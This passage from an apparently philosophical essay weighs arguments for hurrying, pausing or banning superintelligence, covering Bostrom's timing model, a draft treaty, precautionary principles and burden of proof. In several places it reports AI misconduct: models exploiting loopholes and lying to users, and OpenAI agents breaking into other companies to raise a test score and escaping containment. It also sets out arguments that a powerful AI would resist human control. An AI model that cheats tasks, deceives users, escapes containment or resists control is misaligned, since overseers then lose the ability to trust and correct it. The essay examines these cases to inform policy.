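In Bostrom's model, the wait is longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The wait can be long even though the model counts only people alive now. In July 2026 a group that included two *AI 2027* writers proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who accepts Irving's 50% and expects safety work to remove 10% of the risk each year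 gets nearly the same delay from Bostrom's model.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left to live, which together imply that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.76%, because most people alive today are decades from old age. With today's real death rate, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 6% risk instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then roughly a decade instead of eight months.

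Bostrom adds several complications. The table shows how long it is best to wait if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each later year of life counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
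| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting later years favors waiting because it shrinks the value of living for centuries, while the years that people could lose soon keep most of their value. Assuming that life improves after launch favors speed, since people miss out on the better life while they wait. Under the last assumption, people are more cautious. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, even though the gamble would leave their remaining years unchanged on average. Even with this caution, launching at the best date in the bottom row carries a chance that everyone dies of about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

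In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety work speeds up once developers have the finished system, because they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and then 5% a year for five years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, and the risk at launch is still about 26%. Bostrom therefore favors moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also run informative tests, they should not fix a launch date in advance, but launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

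### From the best date to a duty

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and that other important factors would affect which date is best overall. When a commenter thought he was calling a 97% risk acceptable, he replied that this description would be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level.

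To get from his optimum to a duty, someone would have to add at least these premises:

- Superintelligence really would deliver the cures, and to most people.
- Nothing less dangerous would deliver them nearly as soon.
- Killing people is no worse than failing to save them.
- Society may leave future people out of the decision.
- Society must choose the best date, or something very close to it.

The last premise is weak here because missing the best date often makes little difference. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. On Bostrom's basic model, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, waiting the ideal eight months gives about 1,121, and waiting five years gives about 1,094. A government that waited five years would do slightly worse by this standard, but that alone does not seem to make waiting wrong.

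The best launch date also differs from person to person. A man of 85 with heart failure may have good reason to want a launch that would be far too risky for his granddaughter, who could wait 20 years for a safer one. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time. That is a reason to take their interests seriously, but it doesn't show that the granddaughter must accept the risk.

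### Whether superintelligence would bring the cures

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) argues that people take the benefits of superintelligence on faith. Animals are intelligent in many different ways, and a system that exceeds humans in some of them may lack the particular abilities needed to end poverty or disease. Enthusiasts rarely explain how greater intelligence would solve these problems. The paper also doubts that present methods will lead even to human-level AI, but this doubt looks much less persuasive after the progress Todd documented. Its request for specifics is still reasonable, because even a brilliant biologist has to find out what a drug does in a human body.

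New treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. Bostrom acknowledges this delay for AI that falls just short of superintelligence, but his model assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence lowers everyone's death rate immediately. The delay wouldn't by itself justify waiting, since launching a year later would also push the cures back a year. It matters more whether the cures would reach everyone. One commenter imagines that only the world's 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify almost no risk.

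Another commenter points out that some outcomes are worse than death. If AI obeyed a few powerful people, they could keep everyone else in servitude forever. Bostrom's basic model counts a failed launch as zero further years of life, so it can't represent a future worse than death.

None of this shows that the cures are unlikely. If the risk of disaster were only 10%, a launch that extended people's remaining 40 years of life to 45 would be better than never launching. At Irving's 50%, an advocate has to give reasons to expect a revolution in medicine that reaches most of humanity.

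### Whether anything less would do

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want superintelligence eventually but think that rushing would kill the people it was supposed to save. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. Researchers can work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and use narrower AI systems to speed up the work. People who would die too soon could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine could revive them.

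Part of this disagreement is about the size of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain, and by Bostrom's own formula, never launching is better than launching now if the chance of disaster is above 97%. But the point about alternatives also matters to people who think the risk is much lower. The only lives lost to a delay are those that superintelligence would have saved and nothing else would save in the meantime. If ordinary research and narrower AI could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, each year of delay would lose half as many lives.

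Bostrom agrees that progress against aging would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay might carry less risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. But he told commenters that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. He also thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods of preserving bodies work, but almost nobody uses them.

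One commenter complained that Bostrom estimates the pace of safety work in great detail but never says how likely a breakthrough against aging is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied but gave no number. The complaint is fair, because the third line of the argument claims that superintelligence is necessary, so its defenders have to show how much would remain undone with only narrower AI. That might be a great deal, but slow progress in the past is weak evidence about what researchers with powerful new tools could do.

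### Saving and killing

Andreessen equates stopping a rescue with killing when he uses the word "murder". Two commenters on Bostrom's paper argued about a milder version of this claim. One said that delayed medicine is a benefit people don't get, rather than a harm someone does to them. A patient can sue the factory that gave her cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. The other answered that a government that bans AI is more like someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

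The surgeon example shows that blocking a rescue can be a serious wrong. But the surgeon endangers only the patient, and a superintelligence might kill everyone. A case from Philippa Foot fits better. You are driving to save five people from drowning, and the only road is so narrow that you would have to run over a man trapped on it. Foot thought you must stop, even though five will die instead of one. If so, a bystander who blocks your car doesn't murder the five. The size of the risk matters too, since an ambulance driver may speed to a hospital despite a tiny chance of hitting someone. Whether launching a superintelligence is more like the ambulance or Foot's case depends on how dangerous the launch is, and perhaps on whether the people at risk have agreed to it.

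Some philosophers deny that killing is worse in itself than letting someone die. James Rachels asked readers in 1975 to imagine one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans the same crime but finds the boy already drowning and just watches. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. If he was right, society should compare how many people a delay would save and lose, and a year's delay would again have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save more people than it loses. If killing one person is as bad as failing to save five, a reduction of 0.15 points is enough.

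Another commenter's example suggests that Bostrom's readers won't accept a comparison of numbers alone. In the example, one launch is certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. A second launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Under Bostrom's simplest model, the two launches have equal value. Most people would find the first monstrous, even though its survivors could have descendants, which makes it better in one way. Bostrom answered that his simplest model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology progress, even if the results are equally good.

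That is a sensible answer, but someone who gives it can no longer treat all deaths alike. The distinction between killing and failing to save also matters more for companies than for governments. A company that launches a system that kills people has killed them, whereas by holding back it would at most have failed to save people. A government chooses between permitting someone else's dangerous act and blocking someone else's rescue. The argument from lives lost is therefore somewhat weaker as a claim that developers must launch than as a claim that governments must not stop them.

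### Leaving out future people

Bostrom had argued in "Astronomical Waste" that a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify an enormous delay, so it is surprising that his new paper leaves out future generations. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper came as a shock. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly counts their well-being, not their preferences. Many people care about what happens after they die. Häggström expects that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent.

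In replies to commenters who raised similar points, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and noted that his paper discusses love for children and grandchildren, which favors waiting. But people also love their parents, which favors speed. He thinks counting only existing people may be one part of a more complicated moral view, or one party in a moral parliament, though he doesn't claim it is correct. He thinks philosophers learn something by working out what each part implies. He added that voters and governments already behave more as if they cared about living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

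A critic answered that governments also care about the future. If everyone alive became infertile but lived happily for the rest of their lives, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, even though existing people might be no worse off by the model's standard. This is a good counterexample to leaving future people out completely, but it doesn't show that they should count as much as living people.

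Even a little concern for future people can greatly lengthen the wait in Bostrom's basic model. One commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for another 1,008 years. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years.

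Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) helps explain this. People who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity, because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, and safety work again removes 10% of the risk from AI each year, then humanity should launch AGI only once that risk falls to about 1%, compared with Bostrom's limit of 19% for existing people.

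Häggström accuses Bostrom of using his disclaimers as a "deniability clause" so that, if anyone objects that the advice is reckless, he can say he was only working out what follows from one perspective. The disclaimers are too clear and frequent for a careful reader to miss. But in his conclusion, Bostrom also states unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical lesson. Those remarks depend on the premise that future people may be left out of consideration, which he doesn't defend in the paper. Häggström also feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead, though by September Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

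### Whether a pause would end the chance for good

The strongest reason to hurry would be that a delay might become permanent. wolajacy argued in November 2026 that AI progress depends on steadily cheaper computing and growing investment. Cheaper computing brings progress slowly, and the recent speed comes from investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would destroy the momentum, and the investors it scared away would be hard to win back. So a pause now would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress.

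This is a plausible account of how a pause could last longer than anyone intended, but AI can recover from a winter. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back both times. Computing would keep getting cheaper during another winter, so a restart would need less money each year. A 40-year delay would be a disaster for most adults alive today, and should worry anyone who counts only existing people, but those who also count future people have much less reason to fear a winter that eventually ends.

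Bostrom describes other ways for a pause to become permanent. Under a strictly enforced global ban, development could not continue in any country. Leaders who intend to launch superintelligence might also keep deciding to wait a little longer.

His basic model can be used to calculate how likely a pause would have to be to become permanent before launching now was the better choice. Suppose safety work halves the risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and the best pause, of nearly four years, gives about 1,230. If the pause becomes permanent, people get only their 40 years. Pausing is still better if the chance of permanence is below about 45%. If the risk starts at 20%, that limit falls to about 12%. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by only 10% a year, pausing gains so little that even a one-in-1,000 chance of permanence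 would make launching now better. These limits would all be higher for someone who gave any weight to future people, provided that a permanent ban still left room for a good future.

wolajacy therefore needs a high probability of permanence if the danger is great and safety work is fast, but only a low one if the danger is moderate and safety work is slow. The kind of pause matters as well. Bostrom's brief pause would begin after developers had a working system, when investors could already see what they would get by waiting.

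## The argument that superintelligence must not be built yet

Most people who want to ban superintelligence would lift the ban once developers could build it safely. In the last months of 2025, a book, a public statement and a draft treaty argued for this kind of ban, but they make different claims.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most confident claim in their book, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*), everyone on Earth will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think humanity would lose control by default. The claim is conditional. It includes no prediction of when superintelligence will arrive, and it leaves open that people could build it safely with methods and knowledge nobody has yet.

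The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would not end before scientists broadly agreed it would be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. Early signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the Statement had more than 71,000 signatures. It gives no probability of disaster, so someone who put the danger at 2% could sign it. Someone who mainly feared for jobs or civil liberties could sign it too.

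Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to put a ban into effect. It would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid new models that use as much training as some already released. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They work at the institute that Yudkowsky founded, but they don't rely on the book's claim that extinction is nearly certain. They think even a 10% chance of it should be enough to justify a ban.

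Signing the Statement therefore doesn't commit anyone to the treaty's limits, and refuting the book wouldn't refute the other two.

### The shared argument

The case for a ban runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can build superintelligence, and may do so soon unless someone stops them.
2. Present methods would give it dangerous aims.
3. Nobody could then stop it.
4. Without a ban, safety research won't solve these problems in time.
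5. A ban would hold for long enough to solve them.
6. The costs of a ban are acceptable.
7. So governments must ban superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

The argument also needs the moral premise that governments must protect people from extinction when they can do so without sacrificing too much. Few people reject this premise, so most of the dispute is about the numbered lines.

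In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive, and they find four main ways. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to do so.

There is now less reason to hope that scientific barriers will stand in the way of superintelligence. Some philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising, but Cappelen and colleagues answer that the danger doesn't depend on this. Millions of AIs with merely human ability could threaten humanity by their numbers if they were in charge of much of the economy and its weapons. Scher and colleagues report that independent experts' median forecasts for when AI could automate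 AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and Todd's record of such forecasts suggests that they have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. The premise is only that superintelligence may come soon, which is hard to deny on this evidence.

### Whether its aims would be dangerous

Engineers build an AI with an automatic training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than specifying its aims by hand. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system would do in a situation unlike any it has encountered. Scher and colleagues conclude that present methods are prone to produce agents whose aims conflict with ours.

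The behavior of recent models supports part of this argument. Scher and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that models tended to exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although developers tried hard to prevent both. This was especially true of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Users could also fairly easily word requests to get output that developers meant to block. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies to raise a test score cheated more seriously, but cheating on a task is very different from wanting to kill people.

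Scher and colleagues argue that developers who haven't solved these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones before someone builds superintelligence. They add that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake.

The failures show that present methods are unreliable, but they don't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nothing like these methods could ever work. Better behavior from the next models wouldn't settle the matter either, because a superintelligence would face situations further from its training than any model has yet.

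Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to expect conflict even if training improves. Humans and powerful AIs would compete for scarce resources, and humans plan to keep AIs under control, which an AI with almost any goal has some reason to resist. This makes conflict plausible, but conflict wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction. States with opposed interests often bargain, and an AI might settle for legal rights or a share of the resources. It's much less clear that the AI would keep the bargain once it no longer needed anything from us.

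Some writers think the case for caution doesn't depend on the AI's aims. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. People who find a rebellious AI far-fetched can still accept this argument, which would support a ban on its own if no lesser measure could keep such power from those who would misuse it.

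Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence is itself dangerous. Horseshoe crabs have survived for about 450 million years without it, while our species has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own survival. He infers that even well-aligned AI would carry this risk and that its makers have a duty to be cautious. However, one intelligent species is too small a sample to show much. Klotz also doesn't ask anyone to abandon AI research.

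### Whether people could stop it, or make it safe in time

Dangerous aims would matter less if people could always switch the system off. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they could, because safeguards would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful, and their reliability has limits. Even a 1% chance of disastrous failure each year would add up to a 63% chance over a century. But Cappelen and colleagues are considering the next few thousand years, and the case for a ban now requires a much nearer danger. The escape of OpenAI's agents is better evidence of such a danger, because it shows that containment already fails sometimes, though so far without serious harm.

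AI companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. However, people can often check a solution they couldn't have found, so they might be able to use work from a system they don't trust. Checking is much harder when the solution has to work on a superintelligence that nobody can safely test.

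A ban would also limit safety researchers, who would mostly have to study models no more advanced than those that existed when the treaty began. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time weren't worth studying for safety research, and Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once developers have the finished system. Safety research may well be too slow without a ban, but advocates also have to show that it would succeed under the treaty.

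### Whether a ban would hold, and what it would cost

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect forbidden training, because it takes thousands of expensive chips that come from only a few suppliers. But better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations, which would need no approval, could match a run of 10²⁴ operations today, which the treaty would forbid. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. Research is harder to monitor than training, but they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to keep track of.

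In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a former British minister, calls international agreement "not only possible but necessary". He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. The convention shows that countries can give up a weapon together, but they would be more tempted to cheat on an AI ban, because AI, unlike nerve gas, could cure diseases and make its owners rich. The ban would also fail if a capable rival stayed out. Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months.

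Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave some dangers. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* risks, such as nuclear war, and *accumulative* ones, which build up like the hidden weaknesses of banks before a financial crisis. Governments, markets and armies could come to depend on ordinary AI systems, and a single shock could then make them all collapse, even if no one had built a superintelligence.

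The drafters acknowledge that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would start at once and the protection would come much later.

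In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now and from the good it could do, including against other threats to humanity. They also see a conflict of interest when technology companies lead the debate. Neither objection makes the danger less real, but supporters of a ban must weigh the benefits it would prevent, including any lives an AI system would have saved by stopping a pandemic.

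### How the premises combine

A chain of uncertain premises is less likely to be true than any one of them. Suppose someone is 80% sure that superintelligence is within reach, 80% sure that it would then have dangerous aims, 80% sure that nobody could then stop it and 80% sure that safety research would not have solved the problem by then. The chance of disaster is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 60% for each premise, it is about 13%. (Each figure has to assume that the earlier premises are true. Someone who forgets this may underestimate the danger, since whatever makes an AI's aims hard to understand may also make it hard to stop.)

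Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the premise that someone will build superintelligence, because they claim only that disaster would follow if someone did. But to be 95% sure of that claim, they would still have to be about 98% sure of each of the other three premises. The evidence from present models doesn't justify that much confidence.

The same arithmetic is a problem for optimists. In Cappelen and colleagues' scheme, humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. Someone who gave each an even chance of working, given that the others had failed, would put the chance of destruction at 6%. To put it below 1%, they would have to be more than 68% confident in each.

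A ban can be worthwhile at risks far below 95%. Consider someone who counts only the lives of people alive today, and who believes that superintelligence would prevent every death if it didn't kill everyone. This person has the most to lose from waiting. At present death rates, about 7.5% of people would die during a ten-year ban. If *p* is the chance of extinction without the ban and *p*′ is the chance after it, the ban saves more lives when

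0.925 × (1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*.

| Risk without a ban | Risk after ten years must be below | Share of the risk the ban must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.6% | Less than 1% |
| 41% | 36% | 12% |
| 13% | 6% | 54% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5% | Not possible | More than all of it |

At a 95% risk, almost any improvement justifies the wait, because so few people would survive a launch to enjoy its benefits. As the risk falls, the argument depends more on how well the ban would work. At a 5% risk, no ten-year ban is worth it by this measure, but a three-year ban is if it removes a little under half of the risk.

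The treaty's drafters have a harder case to make because their ban could last for decades. More than a fifth of the people alive today would die during a 30-year ban, so on these assumptions a 10% risk of extinction couldn't justify one. To defend the ban, the drafters could add to their 10% premise by arguing that superintelligence would prevent far fewer deaths than assumed, that killing people is worse than failing to save them, or that future people count. On an impersonal view, even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a 30-year delay.

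### Precautionary principles

All these calculations use probabilities that nobody knows. A *precautionary principle* is supposed to guide decisions without them. Many versions exist, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the best-known wordings.

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments may not put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible threats to the environment merely because scientists aren't fully certain about them. A government would violate this principle if it refused to act on AI merely because nobody had proved the danger, but not if it studied the danger and chose something milder than a ban. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists still disagree about the threat of extinction from AI, international law could in theory require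 precautionary regulation.

The stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 says that if an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even when science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. Martin Peterson has formulated an even stricter rule, which excludes any option with a nonzero chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level.

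Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited principle in 2006. It uses the *maximin* rule, which compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Followed everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid. Offered a choice between a prize of 7 or 6 and a prize of 15 or 5, it takes the first, even if the 15 is 99% likely. Drawing on Rawls, Gardiner would follow it only under four conditions:

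1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Buying home insurance is an everyday case. You don't know whether your house will burn down, you would hardly miss the premium, and you couldn't afford to lose the house.

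### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

The probability of extinction from AI is uncertain enough to meet this condition for using maximin. Estimates range from 0.38% to near-certainty, and forecasters' past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a possible case in which people can't assign probabilities at all, and grants that maximin is tempting in such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares can't appeal to uncertainty about the probabilities, because they claim to know that disaster is almost certain. But if they are right, they don't need maximin.

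The threat of extinction from AI also seems realistic. This matters because, as Jeroen Hopster observes, everyone who works on the principle appears to agree that a far-fetched fantasy can't justify precaution. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

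AI differs most from insurance in how much people care about the gains. For someone with a fatal disease, the worst outcome is death under either a ban or a launch, so the chance of a cure matters most. Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Anyone who sees human extinction that way can accept the condition, but they have already decided the main question. A short ban meets the condition more easily than a long one, because most people would still get the gains later.

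Maximin also requires a safe option. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* reads Gardiner's conditions more strictly than the encyclopedia does: the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe and must sacrifice very little. A ban on superintelligence meets neither condition. A country might build it in secret, or an attempt to enforce the ban might start a nuclear war. If the worst outcome of a ban is also extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer it.

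So Gardiner's principle doesn't show that governments must adopt the treaty, though it gives some support to a brief pause with light enforcement. Philosophers also dispute the principle. Steel objects that when its four conditions are met, the decision is so easy that other rules would usually give the same answer. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that the principle matches our intuitions about when to be careful.

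*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on the worst case. One is pessimism about unknown probabilities, and the other is the view that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone who takes the drafters' 10% at face value could use the second reason, but would have to say how much extra weight extinction should get.

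### Whether precaution also forbids the ban

According to Steel, critics of the precautionary principle usually argue that it is either trivial or incoherent. The weak version is trivial, they say, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The strong version is incoherent because precautions have dangers of their own. For example, a rule against anything that might cause extinction would forbid building superintelligence. It would also forbid banning superintelligence, because a ban might cause extinction through a war over enforcement or by depriving humanity of the AI that would have stopped a pandemic.

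Some defenders would apply the rule only to dangers that meet a minimum standard of evidence. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own dangers also meet that standard. Others say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the developer's risk should count for more. But enacting a ban is also an act, so the government causes any harm the ban does.

Steel's own solution is *proportionality*, which he defines by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. He thinks, for example, that precaution couldn't justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq if no version of the principle could consistently recommend it. *Efficiency* means that among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly are preferable.

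A defender of the ban could replace "might possibly cause extinction" with "would cause extinction by a mechanism that credible evidence supports". Models that cheat and lie, and agents that escape, are at least some evidence of such a mechanism for superintelligence. If there is no comparable evidence that a ban would end in extinction, the revised principle supports the ban without also ruling it out. This depends on the details of the ban. A treaty enforced by inspections and sanctions meets the condition more easily than one enforced by threats to bomb a nuclear power's data centers.

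Efficiency is harder to satisfy. The defender has to show that less burdensome policies wouldn't be enough, such as the slowdown that Amodei proposes or a ban that begins only when tests show that models are dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. This is a serious reason not to wait, though it doesn't show that the limit has to be as low as 10²⁴ operations. Steel also distinguishes what precaution recommends from what anyone is obliged to do, so even a ban that passed both tests would need a further argument to show that it is obligatory.

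Vredenburgh adds that the answer depends on which decisions a government considers together. Each slightly better model may add very little risk and bring large benefits, so precaution may permit or even require its release. Yet the whole series of models may carry enough risk to justify a ban. The principle includes no rule for whether to judge each model or the whole series. She expects politicians to think in the short term, as they have about climate change. Still, a government considering a treaty is choosing a policy for the whole series, so it has good reason to add up the risks.

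### Who bears the burden of proof

The Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers, since the ban would continue until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe. Cappelen and colleagues put it on people who doubt the danger, requiring them to say which of the four ways of surviving they expect to work and why. Critics of a ban often assume instead that people may build what they like until someone proves it harmful.

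The burden of proof in a debate about how likely disaster is differs from the burden in a decision about what to permit. In the debate, neither side's view should be the default, because "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will be fine" are both forecasts that need evidence. Cappelen and colleagues are right that optimists often leave their forecast unstated, but asking for it doesn't show that it is wrong. A regulator deciding whether to permit something, however, has to act while the evidence is incomplete. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, partly because they are best placed to run the trials. The Internet Encyclopedia also notes that if a product is legal until someone proves it dangerous, its maker may prefer not to find out whether it is.

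The encyclopedia describes bearing the burden of proof as meeting a set standard of evidence, which doesn't require proving safety with absolute certainty. It also mentions a proposal to share the burden, in which those who want regulation first offer some evidence of serious harm and developers then supply information about safety. Advocates of a ban have offered the evidence that this proposal requires of them.

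Developers would find it very hard to show that a superintelligent system is safe. If a system passes *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, all of them like the real situation. No one can run such tests for a takeover by superintelligence, so developers would have to rely on understanding why the system is safe.

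Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to judge whether decision-makers have that understanding. The decision-makers would have to explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it, revise it, and record what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as an extreme case. They found that the evidence may have to be theoretical where nobody can measure a system directly, and that high stakes call for much more detailed justification. They add that it may be useful to learn that decision-makers cannot understand a very advanced AI. A regulator could reasonably treat that inability as a reason to refuse permission.

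### Whether a temporary ban would become permanent

If the standard of proof is too high, a temporary ban will never end. Some moratoriums have been brief. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and they soon resumed them under safety rules. But in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to abandon it.

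Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban they propose. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a single project under global monitoring. But researchers can't build that record on systems that nobody may train, so the experts would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power, and each extra condition gives someone another reason to keep the ban.

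The Statement's other condition, public approval, may be easier to meet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, which suggests that many would accept it once that is shown.

The political movement that wins a ban could make the ban harder to lift. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred think that workers who fear for their jobs could force governments to adopt one. They acknowledge that such a movement might stall alignment research or make it disreputable, because if the research succeeded, the systems that replace workers would return. But the movement might instead learn to distinguish safety research from other AI research. They also warn that if companies kept improving AI in private during a ban on its use, lifting the ban would release very capable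 systems all at once. A government that foresaw this might prefer to keep the ban.

For people who count future generations, a permanent ban could itself be a catastrophe. Suppose a ban would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 3%, and a future without superintelligence would be worth a tenth as much as a good future with it. The ban would then be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 8%. If the ban would lower the risk from 50% to 25%, the limit would be about 38%. These limits depend heavily on how good life without superintelligence could be. If a future without it were worth half as much as a good future with it, the limit would rise to 15% in the first case, and in the second case even a ban almost sure to be permanent would be worthwhile.

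Governments can influence these chances when they write the ban. An expiry date would end the ban unless supporters renewed it, whereas the Statement and the treaty would keep it until someone showed that the conditions had been met. The expiry date protects against a ban that continues only out of habit, but it would also let companies resume work if disputes between governments prevented renewal. Governments could instead agree beforehand on the tests that would end the ban, but no one yet knows which tests a safe superintelligence would have to pass.

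## Whether developers may risk other people's lives without consent

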